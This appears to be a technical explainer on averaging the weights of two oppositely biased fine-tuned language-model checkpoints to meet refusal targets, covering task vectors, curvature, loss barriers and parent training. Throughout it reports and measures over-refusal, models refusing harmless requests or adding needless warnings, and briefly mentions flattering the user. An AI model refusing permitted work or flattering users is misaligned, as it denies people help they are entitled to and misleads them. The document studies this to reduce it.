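# Merging oppositely biased checkpoints to hit a behavioral target

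## Fine-tuning, behavioral targets and weight averaging

Merging oppositely biased checkpoints adjusts the behavior of a neural network, usually a large language model, without further training. A developer takes two versions of the same model that err in opposite directions from a desired behavior and averages their weights, hoping that the result lands between them. The behavior is typically how readily the model refuses requests. Developers train language models to decline dangerous requests, such as requests for help building a weapon, but a model that learns to decline too readily will also turn away a novelist who asks about poisons.

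In an invented example, a developer wants a model that refuses at most 5% of harmless requests and answers at most 2% of dangerous ones. One training run produces a model that refuses 18% of harmless requests and answers 0.5% of dangerous ones. A second run, with gentler settings, produces a model that refuses 2% of harmless requests and answers 9% of dangerous ones, so each model misses one of the two targets. Real releases have milder versions of this problem. Anthropic reported that on cyber-related coding tests, its Claude Sonnet 5 model refuses malicious requests much more reliably than the earlier Sonnet 4.6, but also refuses more harmless ones.

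### Fine-tuning and hyperparameter search

A language model is a large mathematical function that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. Its weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine what the function computes, and a checkpoint is a saved copy of all the weights. Developers rarely train a model from scratch for each new purpose. They start from a base model, which has already learned from a large and general body of data, and fine-tune it, which means they continue training it on a smaller set of examples chosen for the purpose. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, write this as θ = FineTune(θ₀, h), where θ₀ is the base model's weights, h is the settings of the run, and θ is the resulting weights. Two runs with the same θ₀ and different h produce two checkpoints with a common origin, which merging depends on.

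Developers teach a model to refuse by fine-tuning it on harmful requests paired with refusals. This tends to make the model refuse ordinary requests too. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, trace this over-refusal to harmless cues in the training requests, which the model learns to treat as reasons to refuse.

The settings in h, called hyperparameters, include the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights), the number of passes over the data, the weight given to each part of the training objective and the proportions of different kinds of data. Developers can adjust some of them to change behavior by degrees. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) fine-tuned 21 checkpoints of Llama, Meta's family of open models, on mixtures with seven shares of harmful examples, using three random seeds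 for each share. Harmfulness almost always rose with the share, with a rank correlation of 0.96.

The standard way to choose such a setting is a hyperparameter search. The developer trains a model at each of many settings, scores them all on held-out validation data, keeps the best one and discards the rest. This is simple and works, but each candidate requires a full training run, and if the behavior changes steeply with the setting, the developer may have to train many candidates before one falls inside the target.

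### Two rates, a target and the Pareto front

A model's overall refusal rate does not show whether the model refuses the right prompts. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) therefore scores 21 open models on two rates. The over-refusal rate is the probability that a model refuses a benign prompt. The harmful compliance rate is the probability that it produces unsafe content in response to a toxic prompt. A behavioral target sets a maximum for each rate, such as the 5% and 2% above.

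Overall accuracy can hide a complete failure on one type of case. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) tests whether an AI agent correctly chooses between proceeding with an action and holding back. A rule that always proceeds gets 52.8% of the cases right but fails every case that calls for holding back. Actual models make the opposite error far more often. Across 30 model configurations, they held back in 28.1% of the cases where they should have proceeded and proceeded in 1.0% of the cases where they should have held back.

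When models are compared on two rates, one model dominates another if it is at least as good on both and strictly better on one. The Pareto front is the set of models that no other model dominates. Five of the models that Al Hasan and Biswas tested on OR-Bench, a set of prompts built to expose over-refusal, give a small example.

| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|
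| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% | none |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% | none |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% | none |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% | Qwen, Falcon |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% | Qwen, Falcon, Llama |

DeepSeek, Qwen and Falcon form the Pareto front among these five. Switching from any one of them to another improves one rate and worsens the other, but the two changes can be very unequal. DeepSeek's over-refusal rate is about half a percentage point lower than Qwen's, but its harmful compliance rate is nearly 30 points higher. Only Qwen meets ceilings of 5% and 2%.

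Nobody could average these five models, because they come from different developers and have different architectures. But a developer can plot the runs of a single hyperparameter search on the same two axes, and the best runs will also form a front. Merging at most saves some training runs if the merged model lands on that front, but it improves on the search if the model lands beyond it, with less over-refusal at the same harmful compliance.

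Some evidence suggests that a model can have a low rate of harmful compliance without a high rate of over-refusal. Across all 21 models in the audit, the two rates are nearly uncorrelated (r = −0.032). Anthropic likewise reported that Opus 5 combined a high rate of harmless responses to harmful single-turn requests with one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. But comparing finished models from different laboratories cannot show what happens when one developer adjusts a single setting, where lowering one rate may consistently raise the other.

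The rates also depend on the judge. Al Hasan and Biswas used two language models as judges, which agreed closely on over-refusal but differed substantially on harmful compliance. A ceiling of 2% means little unless the developer has specified both the prompts and the judge.

### Two meanings of "calibrated"

The literature uses "calibration" for two different properties. In the behavioral sense, a well-calibrated model refuses what it should and answers what it should. *VSCBench* (Geng, Li et al., 2025) introduced the term "safety calibration" for this property in models that take both images and text. It scores a model separately on safe queries, where a refusal or warning counts as an error, and on unsafe queries, where it counts as correct. A model that is miscalibrated in this sense misses its target in a known direction, toward too much caution or too little.

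The results include an example of fine-tuning that overshoots. On the image-based part of the test, LLaVA, an open image-and-text model, handled 91.6% of safe queries and 30.5% of unsafe ones correctly. VLGuard, a LLaVA model with additional safety fine-tuning on roughly 2,000 examples, scored 54.0% on safe queries and 62.4% on unsafe ones. The average of the two scores was 61.0% for LLaVA and 58.2% for VLGuard. The comparison is slightly inexact because VLGuard started from an earlier version of LLaVA, but the safety training seems to have mostly exchanged one kind of error for the other.

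The older sense of calibration concerns confidence. If a classifier gives 80% confidence to each of a thousand answers, about 800 of them should be right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size. A classifier can make good decisions and still give unreliable probabilities. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports an example among guard models, which are classifiers that screen text for unsafe content. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the strongest classifiers in the paper, but their confidence estimates were less reliable than those of LLaDA-Guard, which had the lowest average error, 0.0875. The phrase "poor confidence calibration" unambiguously describes a model whose stated probabilities are wrong. Merging can be used for either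 kind of calibration, but success at one is not evidence of success at the other.

### Task vectors and the interpolation formula

Let θ_A be the over-corrected parent, the checkpoint that went too far (too cautious, in the refusal case), and θ_B the under-corrected parent, which did not go far enough. The simplest merge is a weighted average, taken separately for every weight in the network:

θ(α) = (1 − α)θ_A + αθ_B

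When the interpolation coefficient α is 0, the formula returns the over-corrected parent. When α is 1, it returns the under-corrected parent, and when α is 0.5, it returns their midpoint. Producing a new merge takes only arithmetic on saved files, so most of the work is in training the parents and testing the merged models.

A second way of writing the same thing uses task vectors, which come from Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. A task vector is what remains after subtracting the base model's weights from a fine-tuned model's weights, so it records everything that fine-tuning changed. With τ_A = θ_A − θ₀ and τ_B = θ_B − θ₀, substitution gives

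θ(α) = (1 − α)(θ₀ + τ_A) + α(θ₀ + τ_B) = θ₀ + (1 − α)τ_A + ατ_B

The base's coefficients sum to (1 − α) + α = 1, so interpolating between two checkpoints that share a base is the same as adding the weighted average of their task vectors to that base. For example, suppose a parameter is 0.50 in the base, 0.80 in θ_A and 0.40 in θ_B. The changes from the base are +0.30 and −0.10, which average to +0.10. Adding this to the base gives 0.60, which is also the midpoint of 0.80 and 0.40.

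The task-vector form also separates what the parents have in common from what divides them. Write m for the average of the two task vectors and d for half their difference, (τ_A − τ_B)/2. Then

θ(α) = θ₀ + m + (1 − 2α)d

The coefficient α scales only the difference between the parents and leaves their common part m at full strength. If both runs learned to follow instructions through the same changes to the weights, every merge keeps those changes. If the runs differ mainly in how far they pushed refusal, α mainly affects refusal. Real pairs of runs also differ in ways nobody intended, and α scales those differences too.

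Merging can add any number of task vectors to the base model, each with its own coefficient, as in *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025). Interpolation is the special case with two task vectors whose coefficients sum to one. Other merge rules, such as TIES, first prune the task vectors and resolve sign conflicts between them.

This arithmetic works for any two files of the same shape, but the result is usually useless unless the models share a base. Crisostomi (2026) explains why in the doctoral thesis *Model Merging*. Two networks trained from different random starting points can compute the same function with their neurons in a different order, and averaging position by position then mixes unrelated neurons. Pre-training largely fixes the order, and models fine-tuned from the same base inherit it.

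### Model soups and task arithmetic

Researchers were averaging the weights of small networks by the mid-1990s, as Wolfe recounts in the survey *Model Merging*. Two papers from 2022 made the practice common for large pre-trained models.

Hyperparameter search usually keeps the best model and discards the rest. Wortsman and colleagues instead averaged the models' weights and called the result a soup. A uniform soup averages all the models. A greedy soup starts with the best model on validation data, tries the others in order of their score, and keeps each one only if the average gets no worse. In their main experiment, they fine-tuned CLIP, an image-recognition model, 72 times on ImageNet, a standard image-classification dataset. The best single model reached 80.38% accuracy, and the greedy soup, which kept five of the 72 models, reached 81.03%. On five test sets of altered or unusual images,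 the greedy soup scored 50.75%, compared with 47.83% for the best single model. The uniform soup reached 79.97% on ImageNet, slightly below the best single model.

Results were weaker for language models. Greedy soups improved T5-base by 0.1 to 0.8 points on four text classification tasks, but did not improve BERT-base on two of the four. A uniform soup, which averages all the runs without selection, scored zero on a test of grammatical judgment when made from 32 T5-large runs, while the best single run scored 61.7. Soups also did little to improve confidence calibration. Averaging the models' outputs did improve it, but that requires running every model on every input.

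A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closest to merging opposed runs. The researchers varied one setting at a time (the learning rate, the optimizer or the strength of data augmentation), averaged only the two models at the ends of the range, and compared the result with the best single model anywhere in the range. In most cases the average was more accurate. The notable exception had a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ at one end, which is too high for this kind of fine-tuning, and error rose steeply on the path between the two models. The experiment scored only accuracy, so the advantage of averaging may not hold for other measures.

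Ilharco and colleagues added and subtracted task vectors. When they added the vectors for two image-classification tasks to the base model, the resulting model kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of two separately fine-tuned models; with all eight tasks, it kept 91.2%. They observed that vectors for different tasks are usually close to perpendicular, and suggested that this is why the vectors interfere so little. Vectors from two runs that push the same behavior to different degrees may not be close to perpendicular, so they may interfere more.

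Subtraction is closer to this report's subject because it uses a deliberately bad model. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early language model, on toxic internet comments until 57% of its outputs were toxic, up from 4.8%. They then subtracted that task vector from the base, scaled by a coefficient chosen on validation data. Toxic outputs fell to 0.8%, while perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Fine-tuning directly on non-toxic comments did worse on both measures, with 1.8% toxic outputs and a perplexity of 17.2. Subtraction starts at the base and moves away from one bad model, whereas merging opposed parents uses two faulty models and stays between them, as one team did in a 2025 competition on making language models forget selected data.

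Both methods are widely used. According to Crisostomi, companies often use soups to get their best-performing models, while the open-source community prefers to combine models fine-tuned for different tasks; about 30% of the entries on one large public leaderboard of open language models were merges.

The ingredients of a soup are all attempts at the best possible model, and the greedy procedure guarantees a soup at least as good on the validation data as its best ingredient. That guarantee helps little with oppositely biased parents, because each deliberately misses the target and neither is acceptable. In the invented example from the beginning, if both rates changed linearly with α, over-refusal would be 18 − 16α percent and harmful compliance 0.5 + 8.5α percent. Getting over-refusal down to 5% would take an α of at least 0.81, but keeping harmful compliance to 2% would take an α of at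 most 0.18, so no coefficient would do both. A merge of these two parents can reach the target only if the intermediate models' rates fall well below the straight line between the parents' rates.

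## What happens between two oppositely biased checkpoints

If two parents fall on opposite sides of a target on one measure, some merge of them will hit it. A network's outputs change continuously with its weights, so the probability that the merged model refuses a given prompt changes continuously as α goes from 0 to 1, and so does the average of those probabilities over a set of test prompts. In the invented example, over-refusal is 18% at θ_A and 2% at θ_B, so by the intermediate value theorem it equals 5% for at least one α in between.

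This argument doesn't guarantee a usable model. It assumes nothing about the parents, so it would hold even for two unrelated networks whose midpoint produces gibberish. It also covers only one measure at a time. At the α where over-refusal is 5%, harmful compliance could be 1% or 30%.

A continuous change can also be abrupt. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (Yang, Si and colleagues, 2026) interpolated between two releases of Qwen3-4B, a small open language model. The Instruct release answers directly and often fails on hard problems, while the Thinking release reasons at length even about easy ones. The table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks, with answer length as a percentage of the Thinking release's.

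| Weight on Thinking | Accuracy | Answer length | Answers in thinking mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.4% | 37.5% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 81.0% | 36% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 85.3% | 53% | 64% |
| 0.7 | 89.9% | 73% | 100% |
| 1 | 88.2% | 100% | 100% |

The merged model never enters thinking mode at a merging coefficient of 0.3 and always does at 0.7. A developer who wanted it to think on a quarter of the problems would have to search a narrow range of coefficients between those values.

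### Curvature and the chord

Whether a merge can meet two targets at once depends on how the measures curve between the parents. Let f be a smooth measure of the model, such as its average probability of refusing harmless prompts, and let d = θ_B − θ_A. Write g for the gradient of f at θ_A (its slope in each weight) and H for the Hessian (the matrix of its second derivatives). If f is quadratic, its value along the line between the parents is

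f(θ_A + αd) = f(θ_A) + α gᵀd + ½α² dᵀHd

At α = 1 the left side is f(θ_B), so gᵀd = f(θ_B) − f(θ_A) − ½dᵀHd. Substituting this back gives

f(θ(α)) = (1 − α)f(θ_A) + αf(θ_B) − ½α(1 − α)dᵀHd

The terms before the −½ are the chord. A developer could get the chord's score without merging anything, by using a random mixture of the parents that sends each prompt to θ_B with probability α and to θ_A otherwise. The last term is the difference between the merged model's score and the random mixture's. In it, dᵀHd is the curvature of f in the direction from one parent to the other. If f is an error rate and the curvature is positive, the merged model makes fewer errors than the random mixture, and the difference is largest at the midpoint, where it equals dᵀHd/8. If the curvature is negative, the merged model makes more errors.

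Few real measures are quadratic, but the formula holds for any smooth f at each α if H is evaluated at a suitable point on the line between the checkpoints. If the curvature has the same sign along the whole line, that sign therefore determines whether merges score above or below the weighted average of the two checkpoints' scores. Developers can also use the quadratic version to predict the scores of untested merges when choosing a coefficient.

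In the invented example, the chord's midpoint has 10% over-refusal and 4.75% harmful compliance. To meet the ceilings of 5% and 2% there, over-refusal would have to fall at least 5 points below the chord and harmful compliance at least 2.75 points, which requires curvatures of at least 40 and 22. There is no guarantee that both measures curve that much, or even in the same direction.

Wortsman and colleagues note that convexity, meaning positive curvature all along the line, does not guarantee that a merge beats both parents, because the lowest point may be one of the ends. In the quadratic case, the curve dips below both ends only if half of dᵀHd exceeds the difference between the parents' scores. A soup must meet this condition to be worth making, whereas a merge of oppositely biased checkpoints only has to fall far enough below the chord on both rates.

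The Qwen3-4B merges do better than random mixtures of the two releases. At the midpoint, a random mixture would score 83.3% with answers 69% as long as the Thinking release's, while the merge scored 85.3% with answers 53% as long. In the same paper, a merge of a second pair of models did worse than a random mixture. Yang and colleagues merged Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a reasoning model of the same size and tested the results on the 2024 edition of AIME, a difficult mathematics contest. The direct model solved 20.0% of the problems with about 1,500 tokens (word fragments) per answer, and the reasoning model solved 43.3% with about 17,900. The midpoint merge solved 20.0%, the same as the direct model, but used about 15,300 tokens per answer. A random mixture would have solved about 32% with about 9,700.

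### Loss barriers

Researchers usually describe the line between two checkpoints in terms of barriers. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) defines the error barrier on a path as the highest error along it minus the average error of its two endpoints. Two networks are linearly mode connected if the barrier on the straight line between them is approximately zero.

That definition suits endpoints that perform about equally well, which opposed parents do not. If over-refusal fell in a perfectly straight line from 18% to 2%, the highest value would be 18% and the average 10%, and the definition would report a barrier of 8 points where there is none. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) instead measures the largest deviation from the chord:

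barrier = max over α of [f(θ(α)) − (1 − α)f(θ_A) − αf(θ_B)]

This version works for opposed parents, but a developer has to compute it separately for each measure. One measure should be general competence, such as perplexity on ordinary text, because a merged model can have the right refusal rate even when its other abilities have collapsed.

According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), linear mode connectivity commonly appears when two models share an early part of their training, or when someone has reordered the neurons of one model to match the other's. Two fine-tuned versions of one base model fit the first case because they share nearly all of their training. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that fine-tuning moves the weights only a little, which keeps the parent models close together and tightens the theoretical limit on how much a merge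 can lose. *Task Vector Descent* (2026), however, concludes only that a good straight path between fine-tuned language models is plausible.

*Rethinking Heterogeneous LLM Merging* (2026) combined language models of different sizes. When the merge kept the parts that only the larger model had, performance was stable if one model held more than 90% of the weight and collapsed at all other ratios. A merge of oppositely biased checkpoints would be useless if it behaved this way, because its target usually lies well away from both ends.

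Distance between the parents matters less than one might expect. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on four tasks in sequence, once with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, and once with evolution strategies, which tries random changes to the weights and moves toward those that score well. By the end, evolution strategies had moved the weights 94 times as far from the base as GRPO had, in a nearly perpendicular direction. Yet when they merged the two models at three intermediate coefficients, accuracy on every task stayed close to or above the straight line between the parents' accuracies.

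The curvature formula helps explain this, because a long d produces a large dᵀHd only if the measure curves along d. Hoy and colleagues argue that most of the movement under evolution strategies was a random walk through directions that hardly affect the tasks. But both of their parent checkpoints were trained for high accuracy. Oppositely biased parents differ, by design, in directions that strongly affect refusal, so the absence of a barrier in that experiment is only partly reassuring.

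The parents' training length and learning rate also affect how well they merge. In *A Unified Generalization Framework for Model Merging*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned and merged thousands of image classifiers for different tasks. The merged model's accuracy rose and then fell as the number of fine-tuning steps increased. In their theory, longer training brings each parent closer to its own optimum but adds a penalty to the merge, which grows with the number of steps and the square of the learning rate. This is a risk for opposed merging, because training longer or with a higher learning rate is an obvious way to produce an over-corrected parent. In *How Does the Optimizer Implicitly Bias the Model Merging Loss Landscape?*, Zhang et al. (2026) likewise found that the amount of noise in the training steps helps predict whether independently trained models will merge well.

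### Shared, opposed and one-sided changes

A toy example shows what merging does to the separate things each parent learned. Suppose fine-tuning can change only four components of a model, and the task vector has one number for each.

| Component | τ_A | τ_B | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | +1.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Readiness to refuse | +0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Adding needless warnings | +0.4 | 0 | +0.2 |
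| Flattering the user | 0 | +0.4 | +0.2 |

As the task-vector formula implies, the merge keeps the shared change in full, cancels the opposed changes to refusal, and halves the changes toward needless warnings and flattery, each of which only one parent has. At α = 0.25, the refusal component would be +0.3, needless warnings +0.3 and flattery +0.1.

Experiments show a similar pattern in real networks, even though these do not store each behavior in its own number. In *Fuse to Forget*, Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023) fine-tuned BERT to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They added special tokens to some reviews so that a rule about the tokens revealed the answer, and they taught different models different rules. Each model learned its rule almost perfectly. Merging two models with different rules in equal parts produced a model that had lost both rules but classified ordinary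 reviews as well as before. When both parents had learned the same rule, the merged model kept it with only a small loss.

Applying half of a weight change can therefore produce much less than half of its effect on behavior. In *Forgetting of task-specific knowledge in model merging-based continual learning*, Hess, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2025) found the same with image classifiers. They taught one model to rely on a colored patch in the corner of an image and another to rely on a patch of noise. Each model's accuracy on its own cue was above 98.5%, but the merged model's accuracy on that cue dropped sharply as the other parent's share of the merge increased. Accuracy on ordinary images held steady, and rose above both parents' accuracy when the second model had started from the first instead of from their common base.

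Merging also weakens memorization of text that only one checkpoint was trained on. Zaman and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of GPT-2 on 3,000 news articles each, 1,000 of which were common to all three. They measured memorization with a ratio that is 1.00 for the original GPT-2 and lower for a model that has memorized the articles. Each copy scored 0.22 on its own articles. The model made by averaging the three copies' weights scored 0.24 on the common articles but about 0.66 on the rest.

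Merging weakens components that only one parent has. This is useful if those components are accidents of training, but some of them may be skills. If only the cautious parent has learned to detect some kinds of disguised harmful request, the merged model may lose that skill, and harmful compliance will then rise above the chord between the parents' rates. The method works best when both parents detect the same dangers and differ only in how readily they refuse.

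Zaman and colleagues also merged two text classifiers with different social biases, one related to the gender of a text's author and the other to the author's age. Using a slightly different coefficient for each bias, they cut the gap between age groups from 0.185 to 0.063 and the gap between genders from 0.122 to 0.047, while accuracy fell by less than a percentage point. A single model trained on both datasets had a smaller gender gap (0.033) and was about two points more accurate than the merges, but it had a larger age gap (0.099). The two biases were different rather than opposite, so this experiment tests whether merging weakens a bias that only one model has, not whether opposite biases cancel.

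### Moving a threshold and judging better

A merged model can beat the chord for two reasons, and only one of them gives merging an advantage over a hyperparameter search. Suppose a model gives each request a harm score and refuses if the score exceeds a threshold. Scores for harmless and harmful requests are normally distributed with means of 0 and 3, respectively, and a standard deviation of 1 in each group.

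The two parent checkpoints have opposite biases. With a threshold of 0.5, the model refuses 31% of harmless requests and answers 0.6% of harmful ones. With a threshold of 2.5, the rates are reversed.

| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| θ_A, threshold 0.5 | 31% | 0.6% |
| θ_B, threshold 2.5 | 0.6% | 31% |
| Random choice between θ_A and θ_B | 15.7% | 15.7% |
| One model, threshold 1.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
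| Average of θ_A and θ_B | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Average of two models, both with threshold 1.5 | 4.2% | 4.2% |

Moving the threshold to 1.5 lowers both error rates to 6.7%, far below the random mixture's 15.7%. But the model is no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The error rates fall only because it no longer makes many errors of one kind to avoid a few of the other. A hyperparameter search that finds the right threshold does equally well, so a merge that beats the random mixture, even by a wide margin, has not necessarily beaten a search.

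The further drop to 4.2% comes from averaging out some of the noise in the parents' scores. Suppose the noise has a correlation of 0.5 between the parents. The variance of the averaged score is then ¼(1 + 1 + 2 × 0.5) = 0.75, and its standard deviation is 0.87. The average threshold of 1.5 is therefore 1.73 standard deviations from each group's mean instead of 1.5, so both error rates fall.

This gain does not come from the parents' opposite errors. Averaging two models that both had the right threshold of 1.5 would give the same 4.2%. In this example, deliberately training one parent to be too cautious and the other to be too permissive has no advantage over an ordinary soup of well-tuned models.

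Opposed training could still help if it made the parents' noise less correlated. With a correlation of 0.2 instead of 0.5, the error rates would fall to 2.6%. Wortsman and colleagues found some evidence for such an effect. The midpoint's advantage over the average accuracy of its parents grew as the angle between the two task vectors approached 90 degrees. Varying the learning rate, data augmentation or random seed helped produce wider angles. But pushing a parent off target may also make it worse at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. If the mean scores of the two kinds of request were only 2.6 apart instead of 3, the error rates of the average would be 4.7% even with a correlation of 0.2, which would eliminate the benefit.

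Moving a threshold can still be useful because a language model has no threshold that a developer can look up and change. A merge may also produce the 6.7% model with fewer training runs than a search.

### Averaging weights and averaging outputs

The example averages the models' outputs (their scores), whereas a merge averages their weights. For a single linear layer, both give the same result, since ½(W_A + W_B)x = ½W_Ax + ½W_Bx for any input x. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Weight-Averaged Model-merging* that this equality can fail once the layer's output goes through a nonlinear function. A common one is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose a neuron's value before ReLU is +2 in one parent and −2 in the other. Its outputs are 2 and 0, which average to 1. Averaging the weights instead gives a value of 0 before ReLU, and so an output of 0.

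Stacking layers makes the merge's output differ from the average of its parents' outputs even without ReLU. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by u and then by v. If one parent has u = 1 and v = 3 and the other has u = 3 and v = 1, both multiply the input by 3, but averaging their weights gives a network that multiplies it by 2 × 2 = 4. If the parents were half as far apart, with weights of 1.5 and 2.5, each would multiply the input by 3.75 and the merge would still multiply it by 4, so the gap would shrink from 1 to 0.25.

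Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, state the general rule that a weight-averaged model's output equals the average of its parents' outputs plus an error that grows with the square of the distance between the parents and their average. Weight averaging is therefore a reliable substitute for output averaging only when the parents are close together.

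A similar calculation shows which of the two has the lower loss. Consider the cross-entropy loss, which is high when a model gives the right answer a low probability, and output averaging applied to the logits, the raw scores from which a model computes its probabilities. Averaging the logits also beats the chord, because cross-entropy is convex in them. Write C_w for the curvature of the merged model's loss along the line between the parents, and C_o for the corresponding curvature when only the logits change. Each method falls below the chord by about ½α(1 − α) times its curvature, so

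loss of weight average − loss of output average ≈ ½α(1 − α)(C_o − C_w)

Wortsman and colleagues derived this approximation and found that it tracked the real differences well, except at high learning rates. C_o depends on how much the parents' logits disagree about the answers that the merged model considers likely. It is small if the parents nearly agree or the merged model is confident. Neither condition is likely to hold for borderline requests, which matter most, when the parents are opposed. Output averaging should therefore have an advantage on those requests.

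Test results differ on whether interpolating weights or averaging outputs works better. *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (2022) interpolated between image classifiers that favored accuracy on normal images and ones that favored robustness to images altered to fool them. Changing the coefficient smoothly traded one for the other, but averaging outputs gave a better Pareto front, though it took twice the compute for every image.

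In *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025) found the reverse with truly opposed parents. Their models generate the movements of other vehicles to test self-driving software in simulation. They trained both parents from the same pretrained model, one mainly to cause collisions and the other mainly to behave realistically. Averaging the parents' weights gave more realistic behavior at each level of aggression than averaging their outputs did. As the weights shifted from one parent to the other, the merged models' rewards stayed close to a straight line between the parents' rewards or rose above it.

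Nie and colleagues also prove that, if the rewards are smooth and strongly concave near the parents, the best merge falls short of the best possible model for a given balance of the two goals by at most a constant times the squared distance between the parents. In a simplified quadratic case, the best merge matches that model over a range of balances. By definition, no merge can exceed the best possible model. The theorem therefore supports merging as a way to trace the existing front with little compute, as does the related method of rewarded soups, but it gives no reason to expect a merge to go beyond that front.

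*BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag et al., 2026) compared weight averaging with logit averaging on small image classifiers trained separately and then aligned by reordering neurons. Single models averaged 94.95% accuracy, the best weight averages 95.16% and the best logit averages 95.79%, so weight averaging captured only about a quarter of logit averaging's gain. Accuracy under weight averaging typically peaked at a mix of about 90% one model and 10% the other, then fell toward the midpoint. Moving the same distance in a random direction produced no such peak, so the second model did contribute something. But when the merged model's answers differed from the nearer parent's, they matched the farther parent's about as often as an unrelated third model's.

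That kind of gain would help little when the parents have opposite biases. Mixing in 10% of the permissive parent might make a cautious model slightly more accurate but still leave it far too cautious. However, these networks had separate random starting points, and fine-tuned versions of one base may behave differently near an equal mix.

### Bias, variance and the similarity of the parents

Ramé and colleagues also broke down the expected error of a weight average into its sources. For M models and squared error, it is

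bias² + (1/M) × variance + ((M − 1)/M) × covariance + a locality term

Bias is the error that remains after averaging predictions over all possible training runs. Variance measures how much predictions vary from run to run, and covariance measures how much two runs' predictions vary together. The locality term is the error added by averaging weights instead of outputs, and it grows with the squared distance between the models. With two models, a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5, the variance and covariance terms add up to 0.75, the same as in the threshold example.

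The formula assumes that all the runs come from the same distribution of training procedures, so they all have the same bias and averaging does not reduce it. Oppositely biased parents are deliberately chosen to violate this assumption. If their biases are b_A and b_B, averaging their outputs leaves a bias of (b_A + b_B)/2, which is zero if the biases are equal and opposite. Merging can therefore correct bias that an ordinary soup cannot. But it does not remove bias that the parents share. If both wrongly refuse questions about poisons in fiction, the merged model will too.

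Greater differences between the parents reduce the covariance term but increase the locality term, because the parents are farther apart. Ramé and colleagues handled this tradeoff by starting all runs from the same point and varying the hyperparameters only mildly. Training parents toward opposite biases requires larger differences than those runs had.

Ghyselincks, Mackenzie and Shelhamer (2026) measured this trade-off in *When is Model Souping Tasty?*. They trained an image classifier, saved it at 26 points during training, and continued from each point with four different optimizer settings. They then averaged the resulting 104 models in all 5,356 possible pairs. The more training two models shared, the more likely their average was to improve on them, but models that shared too much had little to gain. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the models' predicted probabilities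 differ, predicted the outcome fairly well. Pairs with a high divergence merged badly, and pairs with a very low one gained little.

A developer could run the same check on two opposed parents before merging them. The best range would probably be different, because the study scored only accuracy and its models all had the same goal. Two parents with opposite refusal biases will have high divergence on borderline requests even if they are otherwise nearly identical. Divergence on ordinary prompts, where both should behave alike, would better indicate whether the parents differ in more than their caution.

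## Training the two biased parents

Ideally, the parents differ only in caution. The simplest way to get close to this is to train both from the same base with the same recipe except for one setting.

### What the parents should share

The parents must share a base, an architecture and a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens and numbers them. A language model keeps a separate row of weights for each token. If token 500 is "cat" for one parent and "the" for the other, the merge averages the weights of two unrelated words. Adding new special tokens to only one parent can cause a similar mismatch.

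Many developers fine-tune with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the base model and learns the change to each weight matrix as a product BA of two thin matrices. Horoi, Wolf and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Parameter Interference*, advise against merging B and A separately. To see why, suppose each matrix is a single number, and one parent has B = 2 and A = 0.5 while the other has B = −2 and A = −0.5. Both have learned the same change, +1. Averaging the products preserves that change, but averaging B and A separately gives 0 × 0 = 0.

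The two parents' learning rates should also match. Zhang et al. fine-tuned an image model on two different tasks at several learning rates, then merged models across tasks. The best merges paired models with similar, moderately high rates, and models trained at the highest rate merged poorly with all the others. Li et al. call a small learning rate a prerequisite for merging, because performance fell sharply as the rate rose. The findings conflict on very low rates, but very high rates hurt merging in both studies.

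### Choosing the setting to vary

One option is to change the weights in the training objective. If the objective is

L = w × L_harmful + (1 − w) × L_harmless,

where L_harmful penalizes answering harmful requests and L_harmless penalizes refusing harmless ones, a high w gives a cautious parent and a low w a permissive one. Changing the proportions of the training data has a similar effect, since a kind of example that appears twice as often contributes about twice as much to training. In reinforcement learning, the developer can change the weights of the rewards.

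An experiment in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) shows how much data proportions can do. The researchers fine-tuned a version of Llama 3.1 on different mixtures of safety examples and over-refusal examples (requests that look harmful but are not, paired with helpful answers). These are some of the results on their validation prompts:

| Safety examples | Over-refusal examples | Unsafe answers | Over-refusal |
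|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 0 | 0.80% | 12.2% |
| 1,400 | 600 | 1.15% | 5.0% |
| 1,200 | 1,000 | 1.10% | 2.8% |
| 1,000 | 1,400 | 1.50% | 1.0% |
| 1,400 | 1,400 | 1.05% | 1.6% |

Adding over-refusal examples to the mixture changed over-refusal much more than adding safety examples did. With no over-refusal examples, increasing the safety examples from 600 to 1,800 cut unsafe answers from 2.75% to 0.70%, while over-refusal stayed between 11% and 13%.

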